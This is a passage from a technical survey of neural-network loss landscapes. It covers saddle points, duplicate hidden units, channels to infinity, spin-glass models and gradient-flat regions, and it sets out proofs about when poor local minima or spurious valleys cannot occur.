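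The paper's training runs follow the same pattern. From 50 random starts, students with 5 hidden units matched a 4-unit teacher only some of the time, while students with 45 units always did. However, the number of pieces alone cannot explain this. All the pieces, critical and global, have zero volume in weight space, so counting them doesn't show how likely training is to come near one. A 5-unit student may also have stopped at a poor minimum unrelated to identical units.

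### Channels to infinity

Martinelli and colleagues found another way for training to appear stuck. They split a unit in a network with three hidden units and started gradient flow just beside the resulting line of saddle points. From one side of the line, the weights settled at an ordinary minimum, but from the other they entered a channel that runs parallel to the line and seems never to end. In such a channel, the incoming weights of two units become equal, their outgoing weights grow towards plus and minus infinity, and the loss keeps falling, but more and more slowly.

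Let the incoming weights of the two units be w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ is a vector of length 1, and let their outgoing weights be c/2 + a/(2ε) and c/2 − a/(2ε). As ε shrinks to zero, their joint output approaches

cσ(w·x) + a(Δ·x)σ′(w·x).

The first term is an ordinary hidden unit. The second is the derivative of a hidden unit, which the pair approximates by multiplying the small difference between two nearly equal outputs by a large weight. This derivative term is a linear function of the input multiplied by a "gate", σ′(w·x), and engineers deliberately build such gated linear units into some networks. With tanh, one input, w = 1, c = 0 and a = 1, the limiting output at x = 1 is 0.41997. Incoming weights of 1.1 and 0.9 with outgoing weights of 5 and −5 give 0.42101, while incoming weights of 1.01 and 0.99 with outgoing weights of 50 and −50 give 0.41998.

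The descent is slow because the loss exceeds its limit only by an amount proportional to ε², while the outgoing weights grow like 1/ε. The slope along the channel therefore shrinks like ε³, so it becomes a thousand times smaller when the outgoing weights become ten times larger. The walls of the channel also get steeper, with a curvature that grows like 1/ε². Gradient descent becomes unstable once the largest curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, so in practice it stops making progress near the entrance. At that stage, the network has finite weights and an almost constant loss, as it would at a flat local minimum.

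Training often ends in these channels, at least in small networks. Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks with biases and one to three hidden layers from standard random starts. They counted a run as ending in a channel if its weights had become very large, two units had nearly parallel incoming weights, and more than 90% of each update pointed along the channel. A substantial share of runs met these criteria on every data set, and the share was higher when the target function was rougher. The final losses were similar to those at ordinary minima, so ending in a channel is not necessarily bad. In one example with two hidden units, the loss approaches its lowest possible value along a channel, but no finite weights reach it. It is still unknown how often channels occur in large models.

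### How close does training come to these points?

Identical units receive identical updates and never separate, but random initialization almost never produces them. Şimşek and colleagues prove that gradient flow starting with all units different never makes two of them identical in finite time. It can still get closer and closer to a point where two units are identical, and if that point is a minimum, training ends there.

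Martinelli and colleagues trained very simple networks with one to five hidden units, two inputs, one output and no biases, and between 10% and 30% of the runs ended with duplicate units on a stretch of minima. When they added biases, almost no runs ended this way. A bias adds a row and a column to A, so uᵀAu is less likely to have the same sign for every u.

These results contradict a claim in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (Maleknia and Sato, 2026). The paper studies a network with two tanh units, one input and no biases, and states that training misses the global minimum only when the two units start out identical. In this network A is a single number. Unless it is zero, splitting a minimum of the one-unit network gives a stretch of local minima, and training can end at these minima even when the units start out different. The paper proves that, under certain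 conditions, the global minimum is unique up to reordering and sign flips, but this does not rule out other local minima.

Saddle points mostly just slow training down. Near a typical one, the difference between twins grows by a roughly constant factor per step. If that factor is 1.01, the difference takes 463 steps to grow from 0.001 to 0.1. It takes 926 steps if it starts at 0.00001, so twins that start a hundred times closer together need only twice as long to separate. The delay is much longer if the factor is closer to 1, or if training has to pass many such saddle points in turn.

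There is good evidence for such slow phases in small networks. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) conclude from simple models that points with redundant units strongly affect the path of training and cause plateaus. Cousseau, Ozeki and Amari analyse how training moves near these points in *Dynamics of learning in multilayer perceptrons near singularities*. Physicists who studied soft committee machines, networks whose hidden units all have the same fixed outgoing weight, traced the slow start of training to hidden units that behave alike. Şimşek and colleagues also found signs that narrow networks trained on MNIST pass close to a saddle point.

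The evidence for larger networks is weaker. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* suggests only that the flat regions around permutation points could be one cause of slow training. It also cites experiments by Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe, who found plateaus in the loss landscape but reported that training avoided them.

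## Are critical points in large networks mostly saddle points?

In random functions of many variables, nearly all critical points with high values are saddle points, and nearly all local minima have values close to the global minimum. Early experiments suggested that the losses of neural networks follow the same pattern. Later work found that many of the points in those experiments were probably not critical points, so the pattern is plausible for real networks but poorly measured.

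### From coin tosses to random matrices

A critical point is not a minimum if its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. Suppose each of the N eigenvalues is independently positive or negative with equal probability. The probability that all are positive is 2^(−N), which is about one in a thousand for ten weights and 10⁻³⁰ for a hundred. By this reasoning, almost every critical point of a large network is a saddle point.

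The eigenvalues of a random matrix are not independent, though. A symmetric matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b in the other two places has the eigenvalues

(a + c)/2 ± √(((a − c)/2)² + b²).

The two eigenvalues coincide only if a = c and b = 0, so they are rarely close together. Physicists call this eigenvalue repulsion. If the entries are normally distributed with the usual variances, both eigenvalues are positive with probability 14.6%, compared with 25% if their signs were independent coin tosses. In a larger matrix every pair repels, so the eigenvalues are much less likely to all be positive. *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices* shows that for large N × N real symmetric matrices, this probability falls roughly as exp(−N² (ln 3)/4), or about 10⁻¹²⁰⁰ for N = 100.

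Taken literally, this would leave almost no minima anywhere. But the Hessian at a critical point also depends on how high the loss is there. Bray and Dean showed in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces* how this works for Gaussian random functions, whose values at any set of points are jointly normal. Such a function tends to curve downwards where it is high and upwards where it is low. In many dimensions, the eigenvalues at a critical point follow a semicircular distribution whose centre rises as the function's value falls. When the centre is half a radius above zero, about 20% of the eigenvalues are negative. At 0.9 of a radius, 1.9% are negative, and beyond one radius practically none are.

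Critical points at a given height therefore have a typical index, the fraction of eigenvalues that are negative, and points with a very different index are exponentially rare. Since a local minimum has an index of zero, it almost certainly lies near the bottom. Saddle points higher up have many downward directions, but they also have many eigenvalues near zero, so plateaus surround them. Counting symmetric copies as one makes little difference to these proportions, because a saddle point without redundant units has as many copies as a minimum.

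### The first test on neural networks

In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) tested whether neural networks follow the same pattern. They used Newton's method to find critical points of every kind. The method divides the slope along each eigenvector of the Hessian by the corresponding eigenvalue, and it moves toward saddle points, whereas gradient descent moves away from them. On x² − y², a single Newton step from any starting point lands on the saddle point.

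The researchers used small networks and images from MNIST and a set of colour photographs called CIFAR-10, all shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. For MNIST, they ran 200 searches, half from slightly disturbed points along earlier training runs and half from random weights. For CIFAR-10, they started from 100 networks they had trained for 10 to 300 passes through the data. The points they found lay along a rising curve, with a larger fraction of negative eigenvalues at higher error. The distribution of eigenvalues shifted to the left as the error rose, but it was not a semicircle, because a great many eigenvalues were close to zero.

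Dauphin and colleagues concluded that saddle points, not poor minima, slowed training. They proposed the saddle-free Newton method, which divides the slope along each eigenvector by the absolute value of its eigenvalue. On x² − y², one step moves (x, y) to (0, 2y). Starting from y = 0.001, y passes 1 after 10 steps, whereas gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 took 38. The advantage is greater at flatter saddles. On x² − 0.01y², saddle-free Newton still needs 10 steps, but gradient descent needs about 3,460.

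In the experiments on shrunken images, the saddle-free method reached lower training error than SGD or an ordinary damped Newton method, and the gap widened as the networks grew. Dauphin and colleagues also trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with seven hidden layers. SGD stalled at an error of 1.0. Switching to an approximate version of the saddle-free method cut the error to 0.57, below the previous record of 0.69. A network with 120 hidden units that predicted text one character at a time also improved after the switch.

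In these cases SGD had stalled at a point where another local method could still make progress. It's less certain that a saddle point caused the stall, because dividing by small eigenvalues also speeds up progress along a gently sloping valley with no negative curvature. The results on the text task do favour the saddle explanation, since a damped Newton method brought little improvement from the same starting point and the saddle-free method ended with fewer negative eigenvalues than SGD.

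### The spin-glass model

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to explain why a network's loss should resemble a random function. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. If every unit on a path is on, the path contributes its input multiplied by all the weights along the way. Otherwise it contributes nothing. The paper then simplifies this sum with several assumptions:

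- Every path has its own independent, normally distributed input. In a real network with 100 inputs, 25 hidden units and one output, 2,500 paths share 100 inputs.
- Every path is on with the same probability, whatever the input. In a real network this depends on the input and the weights.
- Many weights are redundant, so the network needs only Λ distinct weights, which are spread evenly over the paths.
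- The sum of the squared weights is fixed.

Apart from constants, the loss becomes

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X_{i₁…i_H} w_{i₁} ⋯ w_{i_H},

where H is the number of layers of weights and the coefficients X are independent normal random numbers. This is the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet whose spins are irregularly aligned, and mathematicians had already counted its critical points.

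For large Λ, the critical points with few or no negative eigenvalues almost certainly lie in a narrow band at the bottom of the loss range. With two hidden layers (H = 3), the lowest loss is about −1.657Λ and the top of the band is −1.633Λ, while random weights give a loss near zero. Nearly every local minimum is therefore within 1.5% of the lowest loss. The growth rates given by the formulas imply roughly 10¹⁵⁰ critical points at Λ = 1,000, of which only about a million are minima. Inside the band, however, minima far outnumber saddle points with any given number of negative eigenvalues. So most critical points in this model are saddles, but not at the bottom, where training should end.

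The model describes a landscape with a huge number of different minima that are almost equally good. These minima are not copies created by permutation symmetry, because swapping two weights in the formula pairs those weights with different random coefficients, which changes the loss.

To compare the model with real networks, Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on MNIST images of 10 × 10 pixels. The final test losses varied less as the width increased, even after rescaling. For networks with up to 100 hidden units, they also computed the Hessian and found that the runs ended at minima or at points where only around 1% of the eigenvalues were negative, counting eigenvalues smaller than 0.001 in magnitude as zero.

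The narrowing agrees with the model but is weak evidence for it, since any explanation of why wide networks train more reliably would predict the same. The model also concerns training loss, whereas the experiment compared test losses. The correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500. The paper takes this as a sign that searching for the global minimum of the training loss is not worthwhile.

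The assumptions are a more serious problem. Choromanska and colleagues called them "possibly unrealistic", and three of them, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous, asked in *Open Problem* (2015) whether some could be dropped while keeping the link to spin glasses. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, removed the restriction to ReLU, but they still described the original assumptions as very strong and reported both strengths and weaknesses of the approach. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, researchers have more recently stopped trying to derive explicit links and instead use spin glasses as a convenient setting for studying gradient descent.

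At least one of the model's predictions also fits real networks badly. In the model, reaching the global minimum from another minimum takes exponentially long, so gradient descent stops near the top of the band. But many large networks reach a training loss of almost zero, which is about as low as any setting of the weights could get.

### The view along a straight line

Goodfellow and colleagues studied the loss landscape without searching for critical points. They computed the loss along the straight line between the weights at the start and end of a training run, θ₀ and θ₁, using the points (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ for values of α between 0 and 1. For most of their seven models, including networks with three different activation functions on MNIST and a recurrent network trained on text, the loss fell smoothly from θ₀ to θ₁. They sampled 200 points along the line for one of the MNIST networks and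 found no small bumps.

Some networks were exceptions. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 had a low barrier close to the start. The line for a generative model called an MP-DBM passed through a second minimum with high error, but SGD had gone around it. For one network, a low but steep wall beside the line confined SGD to a narrow canyon. Still, the paper found no sign that local minima or saddle points had slowed SGD, and suggested that the main difficulties were noisy gradients and large differences in curvature between directions.

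The test is weaker than it may seem because we can only draw the line once training has found the end point. Even if the loss falls smoothly along the line, the rest of the landscape may still have obstacles, and SGD doesn't follow the line. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested only models that were known to perform well, so they could not tell whether SGD never meets serious obstacles or only works well on models without them.

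The smooth slope was partly a feature of easy tasks. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) confirmed the slope on MNIST, but in larger, more modern settings the loss stayed high until close to the end of the line. When the line started from weights taken shortly after training began, it crossed a barrier. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) varied the data, the starting weights, the optimiser and the architecture, and found that the shape of the line did not indicate how accurate the trained network would be, so high loss or a barrier along the line is not evidence of poor minima either.

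### Were they critical points?

A search for critical points can get stuck in a local minimum of its own objective that is not a critical point of the loss. One way to search is to minimise half the squared length of the gradient, ½|∇L|². The slope of this quantity is H∇L, where H is now the Hessian. This slope is zero at every critical point, but also wherever a nonzero gradient points in a direction of zero curvature. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) calls such places gradient-flat and shows that Newton-type searches can stop there too.

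A simplified version of their example is the one-variable function x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x. Its slope, x³ − 6x + 9, is zero only at x = −3. At x = √2 the curvature is zero and the slope is 3.34, smaller than at any point nearby. A search that starts at x = 2 and keeps reducing the size of the slope ends at √2, although decreasing x further would still lower the function.

Frye and colleagues first tested a Newton-type search on a network without activation functions, whose critical points are known exactly. The search found them when the cutoff for the squared length of the gradient was 10⁻¹⁰. With a cutoff of 10⁻², the relation between loss and index was badly wrong. They then ran 100 searches on a small autoencoder with two hidden layers and activation functions, trained on 10,000 MNIST images of 4 × 4 pixels. Only 14% of the searches met the strict cutoff after 500 iterations. Another 28% ended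 in gradient-flat regions, and the remaining 58% had reached neither.

A small gradient was not enough to distinguish critical points from gradient-flat ones. One search stopped at a gradient-flat point with a squared gradient length of 2 × 10⁻⁵, smaller than any value seen while training the same network. When the researchers plotted loss against index for the flattest point of each search, they got the same rising curve that Dauphin and colleagues had reported. The few points that passed the strict test did not lie on that curve. They all had a low but nonzero index and the same loss as a network whose weights are all zero.

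The rising curve that Dauphin and colleagues found in 2014 may therefore describe gradient-flat regions. This is hard to check, because they did not report how small the gradient had to be for a point to count as critical, and Frye and colleagues found too little detail to repeat the search exactly. The criticism removes most of the direct evidence that the critical points of neural networks are arranged like those of a random function, but it doesn't show that they are arranged differently. It doesn't affect the counts for random functions and spin glasses, which are theorems, or the lower training errors of the saddle-free Newton method, although it makes the explanation for those lower errors less secure.

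Choromanska and colleagues examined the points where SGD ended rather than the results of a search for critical points, so the criticism doesn't apply to them in the same way. But an SGD run need not end at a critical point, so the low indices they found are weak evidence about critical points in general. In another test, Frye and colleagues' search found a poor local minimum in a network large enough to fit 50 randomly labelled images. Poor minima can therefore exist in networks that are overparameterised relative to their data, and a statistical argument can show at most that they are rare.

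### How gradient descent gets past saddle points

Saddle points would be little better than poor minima if training regularly ended at them. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) illustrates why it does not with the function ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², which has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a saddle point at the origin. A gradient step with learning rate ε turns x into (1 − ε)x and y into (1 + ε)y − εy³. If y is exactly zero, it stays zero and the run ends at the saddle point. Any other small value of y grows, and a random start has probability zero of landing exactly on the line y = 0.

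The paper proves this in general for strict saddle points, where the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. Near such a point, the weights from which gradient descent converges to it lie on a surface that has fewer dimensions than the whole space and therefore no volume. Gradient descent that starts further away must reach this surface before it can converge to the saddle point. If the learning rate is below 1/L, where L is an upper limit on the size of the curvature, each gradient step is a smooth map with a smooth inverse. The set of starting points that reach the surface after any number of steps therefore also has no volume, so a random start falls outside it with probability 1.

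The full guarantee required the saddle points to be countable, but split units produce lines of saddle points, which are uncountable. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the guarantee to saddle points that are not isolated. Neither result covers degenerate saddles or losses with kinks, as in ReLU networks, and neither gives an upper bound on how long escape takes.

In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) constructed a smooth function of d variables on which gradient descent passes d saddle points one after another. Each escape takes longer than the last by a roughly constant factor, so the total time grows exponentially with d. The escapes slow down because, while one variable moves away from zero, the variables needed for later escapes shrink towards zero.

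Suppose every variable starts at 0.1 and the variables escape one at a time. At each step, the escaping variable grows by half, until it passes 1, and those that have not yet escaped are halved. The first four escapes take 6, 16, 44 and 119 steps. The tenth takes about 47,000 and the twentieth about a billion. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) gives a function of only two variables on which escape can take exponentially long.

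Perturbed gradient descent solves the problem by adding a small random displacement whenever the gradient is small and none has been added recently. If each displacement in the example leaves the next variable at a distance of 0.01 from zero, every escape takes 12 steps, from the first to the twentieth. Du and colleagues cite a general bound in which the number of steps grows only with the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of weights. The bound applies to reaching a point with a small gradient and no strongly negative eigenvalue. Such a point may still be a saddle point with slight negative curvature.

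The noise in SGD is not guaranteed to have this effect. Lee and colleagues point out that the earlier proofs require enough noise in every direction, which choosing examples at random often doesn't provide. In an extreme case, SGD never separates two identical hidden units, whereas an independent random displacement of each weight would.

### Measurements on large models

*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) measured the curvature of language models far larger than these test networks. It estimated the eigenvalues for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights and found very large negative ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that training ended near a saddle point, because the researchers didn't know the model's training data and measured the loss on Wikipedia text. A direction that lowers this loss might not have lowered the training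 loss. They also used just ten iterations of their method and called the result "only indicative".

The evidence is more direct for quantization-aware training, which prepares a model to work with weights rounded to a few bits. *WinQ* (2026) reports that such training settles where the gradient is close to zero but the Hessian has more than one negative eigenvalue, and concludes that the weights are near saddle points. A small gradient alone does not prove that the weights are near a saddle point, because gradient-flat regions could look similar.

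The most extensive measurements cover ordinary pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. Cai, Huang and colleagues (*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, 2026) examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million weights. They estimated the curvature of the loss over all the data, because a single batch makes the most negative eigenvalue look more negative than it is, and adjusted the Hessian for the way the optimiser rescales its steps. Negative curvature was present throughout training, but after the initial warm-up its largest magnitude stayed below a tenth of the largest positive curvature.

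If the loss had the same curvature everywhere, any negative eigenvalue would eventually drive the weights away exponentially. Training remained stable in the real runs, so the curvature must change as the weights move. Many runs used a learning rate close to the largest that the positive curvature allows. For plain gradient descent on the full data, that limit is twice the highest rate covered by Lee and colleagues' proof.

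Cai and colleagues compared only the most extreme eigenvalues, so we can't tell from their results how many directions curve downwards. The models were also still learning at most of these checkpoints, so they had not settled at a critical point. For language models of this size, the measurements show training descending through regions with slight negative curvature, but not what kind of critical point, if any, it would reach if it continued.

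## For which networks is it proved that no poor local minimum exists?

The four-weight network has a poor local minimum, so no theorem can rule out poor local minima for every network. The most complete proofs cover networks without activation functions. For networks with activation functions, most proofs require a layer with about as many units as training examples, and they still allow exceptions.

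### Networks without activation functions

A network without activation functions multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, so it can compute only linear functions, but its loss is still not convex in the weights. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that with one hidden layer and squared error, every local minimum is global. As Kawaguchi restates it, their result assumes some conditions on the data and a hidden layer narrower than the input and output layers. Baldi and Hornik conjectured that the same holds for deeper networks, and Kawaguchi proved it for any number of layers of any width, under conditions that are easy to satisfy in practice. Every other critical point is a saddle point, and degenerate saddles occur only with two or more hidden layers.

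The toy loss (vw − 1)² shows how such a proof can work. Its slopes with respect to v and w, 2(vw − 1)w and 2(vw − 1)v, are both zero only at the global minima, where vw = 1, and at the origin. Suppose the origin were a local minimum. Changing v to a small nonzero number δ while w stays at zero doesn't change the loss, so for small enough δ the new point would also have to be a local minimum. But its slope with respect to w is −2δ, which is nonzero, so the origin must be a saddle point.

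Laurent and von Brecht carry out this argument with matrices in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017). Their theorem needs no conditions on the data and holds for any loss that is convex and differentiable in the network's output. However, it requires every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the input layer, or every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the output layer. They also show that the loss has to be differentiable. For example, a network with one hidden unit, incoming weight w and outgoing weights v₁ and v₂ can have the loss |v₁w| + max(1 − v₂w, 0). At w = 0, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0, the loss is 1. Any small change that lowers the second term raises the first by more, so this is a local minimum, although other weights reach a loss of zero.

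If a hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the network cannot compute every linear function. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, show that the guarantee then depends on the squared error, and that other smooth convex losses can have many poor minima. For example, let a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs compute the matrix M, and let the loss be

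2(M₁₁ − 1)² + (M₂₂ − 1)² + 3M₁₂² + 3M₂₁².

With a single hidden unit, M cannot have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The network can reach a loss of 1 with M₁₁ = 1 and all other entries zero. But M₂₂ = 1 with all other entries zero is also a local minimum, and its loss is 2. If all four terms had the same factor, the loss would be an ordinary squared error and would have no poor local minima.

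Kawaguchi also derived a result for ReLU networks by assuming, as in the spin-glass model, that paths switch on at random. Averaging over these switches turns the network into a linear one, so the result has little bearing on real ReLU networks.

Even for linear networks, the theorems do not guarantee fast training. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied networks with one unit per layer, whose output is the product of all the weights times the input. These networks have no poor local minima, but from standard random starting weights, the number of gradient descent steps needed can grow exponentially with depth. The slope with respect to one weight is proportional to the product of all the others, which is usually tiny. With 50 weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, the average absolute value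 of the product of the other 49 is about 0.000016. Shamir's experiments with 25 × 25 weight matrices and two to eight layers suggest that the same can happen in wider networks. He stresses that other starting weights or other versions of gradient descent may avoid the problem.

### A layer as wide as the training set

For a network with one hidden layer and N training examples, the hidden units' outputs form a table with one row per example and one column per unit. For inputs 1 and 2 and two tanh units with incoming weights 1 and 3, the rows are (0.762, 0.995) and (0.964, 1.000). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so suitable outgoing weights can produce any pair of outputs. In general, outgoing weights can produce any N targets if the N rows are linearly independent, which requires at least N units.

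*Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) gives a short proof along these lines, following Yu and Chen (1995). With the incoming weights fixed, the squared error is convex in the outgoing weights, so at any local minimum of the whole loss, the outgoing weights are the best possible for those incoming weights. If the rows are independent, the best possible loss is zero, so the minimum is global. The rows fail to be independent only for a set of incoming weights with measure zero, meaning it has no volume in weight space.

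The notes' conclusion that all local minima are global does not follow. The exceptional set has no volume, but neither does an isolated minimum, so poor minima could all lie in that set. The earlier example with targets 0.65, 1.36 and 0.70 shows that some do. Splitting its single tanh unit into three identical units with equal outgoing weights gives a local minimum with the same loss, 0.1282. The network now has as many units as examples and could fit them exactly with other weights. But its three units always give the same output, so the rows of the table are multiples of one another and the minimum lies in the exceptional set.

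*The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Hein, 2017) extended the argument to deep networks. One layer needs at least N − 1 units, since the next layer's biases act as one more column in the table. No later layer may be wider than the one before it, and the later layers' weight matrices must have full rank. The activation function must be smooth and increasing, like tanh or the sigmoid, which excludes ReLU. Under these conditions, every critical point where the table's rows are independent is a global minimum.

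Their main theorem replaces the assumption of independent rows with the condition that the Hessian for the wide layer's outgoing weights and the next layer's biases, alone or together with later weights, has no zero eigenvalue. But wherever the rows are dependent, some change to these weights and biases leaves the outputs on the training data unchanged, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. The theorem therefore covers no point in the exceptional set.

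Nguyen and Hein conjectured that the exceptional set contains no poor minima. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* disproved this by splitting units, as in the example, and showed that such minima exist in deep networks of any width. It also proved that if the layers after the wide one do not get wider, every poor minimum belongs to a "non-attracting region". Such a region is a connected set of minima, and some points arbitrarily close to it have a path to lower loss that never goes uphill.

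The function x²(1 − y²) has such a region. All points with x = 0 and y between −1 and 1 are local minima with value zero. Moving along x = 0 past y = 1 leaves the value unchanged, but beyond that point the function decreases as x moves away from zero in either direction. Gradient descent can still stop in the region because the gradient there is zero. According to the paper, the noise in SGD should eventually carry the weights out, and a random start is unlikely to end at such extreme minima.

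Fully connected networks rarely meet the width condition. Nguyen and Hein mention two that fall short, one with 10,000 units in a layer and 50,000 training examples, and another with 400,000 units and 1.1 million examples. They expect the landscape to stay benign when the condition is nearly met, but have not proved it. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image, can meet the condition more easily, and *Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs* (2017) proves a similar theorem for some of them. A layer that applies 64 filters at every position of a 224 × 224 image has 3.2 million units, more than AlexNet's 1.2 million training examples. Large language models fall far short of the condition, since they train on trillions of word fragments and their layers usually have only tens of thousands of units.

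Another limitation is that Nguyen and Hein assume some finite weights reach the lowest loss. This assumption fails for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, when a network can classify every example correctly, because larger weights can then always lower the loss further.

### No poor valleys

A weaker guarantee, that the loss has no "spurious valleys", covers more networks, including those with ReLU. The weight settings with a loss of at most c may form several separate pieces. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) defines a spurious valley as a piece that contains no global minimum. If there are none, every weight setting has a path to a global minimum along which the loss never increases.

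A loss surface with no poor valleys can still have poor local minima, as long as they are not strict. The three identical tanh units are at such a minimum. We can shift outgoing weight from one unit to another without changing the loss until one unit has a negative share, and then reduce the loss. Ruling out poor valleys is stronger than ruling out poor local minima in one respect, because it also excludes valleys where the loss keeps falling as the weights go to infinity but never approaches its best value.

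For one hidden layer, Venturi and colleagues prove that N units are enough, with any continuous activation function and any convex loss. If one unit's outputs on the training data are a weighted sum of the other units' outputs, we can transfer its outgoing weights to those units without changing the network's output on that data. The unit then has no effect on the output, so we can change its incoming weights freely until its outputs are no longer a weighted sum of the others'. Once no such unit remains, we move the outgoing weights in a straight line to their best values. The loss never rises on the way, because it is convex in these weights.

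*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) proves that one layer of N units also rules out poor valleys in deep networks with certain piecewise linear activation functions, provided the later layers become narrower. *On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that there are no poor valleys in networks with many direct connections from hidden units to the output.

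Venturi and colleagues warn that when a network is wide enough to fit any N examples, the proof does not use the structure of the problem. It also holds for random labels, so it gives no reason to expect good results on new inputs. They therefore also study the expected loss over a whole distribution of inputs, as if data were unlimited. Linear networks of any depth and width have no poor valleys under squared error. If the activation function is z², a network with n inputs and one output needs only 2n + 1 hidden units to avoid poor valleys. For ReLU and the sigmoid, no width rules them out for every distribution, although the counterexamples use worst-case distributions.

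For more typical data, Venturi and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network has random incoming weights and the target function is regular enough, a path that never goes uphill very probably leads from the starting point to a loss close to the best possible. The remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/width. The path changes only the outgoing weights, and they note that training only these usually works less well in practice than training all the weights. Poor valleys may therefore exist, but in a wide network a typical starting point lies outside the worst of them.

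### Infinitely many units

Placing two networks side by side and halving all their outgoing weights gives a network whose output is the average of theirs. If the loss is convex in the output, the combined network's loss is at most the average of theirs. It needs twice as many units, but this makes no difference in a network with infinitely many units. We can describe such a network by the distribution of its units' weights, and the loss is a convex function of that distribution.

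This does not establish what training does, because gradient descent moves units gradually and does not mix distributions. Trager and colleagues cite two 2018 papers, by Chizat and Bach and by Mei and colleagues, which show that gradient flow avoids poor minima in certain limits. Chizat and Bach's theorem requires the starting weights to be spread widely enough. These results don't specify how many units a finite network needs to behave like the limit.

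Other proofs specify how wide the network must be. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) reports that the proofs of convergence for gradient descent in very wide networks all needed at least on the order of N⁶ units, where N is the number of training examples. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, N⁶ is about 5 × 10²⁸. Such theorems show that extreme width can make training reliable, but they cannot explain why training works in the networks people use.

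### How barriers shrink with width

A recent theorem in Baturin (2026), *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, requires no particular relation between the number of units and the number of examples. It concerns how far the loss must rise on the best path between two weight settings whose losses are at most λ. The usual loss barrier is instead measured along the straight line between the two settings.

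The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, no biases and one output. Each unit's incoming weight vector has length at most 1, and the loss includes a penalty on the absolute values of the outgoing weights. If λ is above the lowest loss that networks of any width can approach, the rise above λ is at most proportional to m^(−1/(n−1)), where n ≥ 2 is the number of inputs. With one input, the rise is zero once the network has four units. A poor local minimum may still exist, but in a wide enough network, a small increase in loss is enough to leave it and reach a much lower loss.

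The proof uses the fact that when many units have incoming weights in a low-dimensional space, some of those weights must be similar. Merging units with similar weights changes the loss only slightly and leaves some units idle. We can then give the idle units the weights of a small network with low loss and gradually reduce the other units' contribution to zero. Repeating these steps from the other endpoint leads to the same small network, so the two paths meet.

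With many inputs, the bound shrinks extremely slowly as the network widens. Doubling the width halves the bound when there are two inputs, but with 100 inputs, as for the shrunken 10 × 10 images, halving it takes 2⁹⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁹) times the width. For levels λ that approach the lowest loss as the network grows, the proven rate is even slower, m^(−1/(n+1)). The theorem applies to cross-entropy but not to squared error, because it requires a limit on how steeply the loss can rise with the output.

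Baturin also searched for paths between trained networks with up to four inputs and 128 units. The loss was quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. For all 720 pairs with at least 16 units, the loss along the better of two constructed paths rose at most 0.000017 above the chosen level. Along the straight line between the networks, upper estimates of the rise ranged from 0.0027 to 0.096. With cross-entropy, the loss rose by as much as 0.1 along some of the best paths found, but the search may have missed better ones. Baturin points out that low barriers do not guarantee that training is fast or that it finds these paths.

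### Where the copies enter the proofs

None of these proofs has to remove symmetry first, because symmetric copies of a network have equal loss. If every local minimum is global, that remains true when we count copies as one. Several proofs use the redundancy. In the toy loss, changing v while w is zero moves between weights that compute the same function, and Baturin's path uses an idle unit to put the other units in the right order.

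In the infinite-width description, the loss becomes convex because any two distributions of units can be mixed. The description also merges reordered copies of a network, since a distribution has no order, but that isn't what makes the loss convex. The four-weight network has only one hidden unit, so it has no reordered copies to merge, and it still has a poor minimum.

Copies do affect how many separate valleys contain global minima. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* showed that 2N units in the first hidden layer are enough to guarantee a single valley, and Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, reduced this to N + 1. If a network has one hidden layer with N units or fewer, and at least as many outputs as hidden units, the set of global minima can be disconnected.

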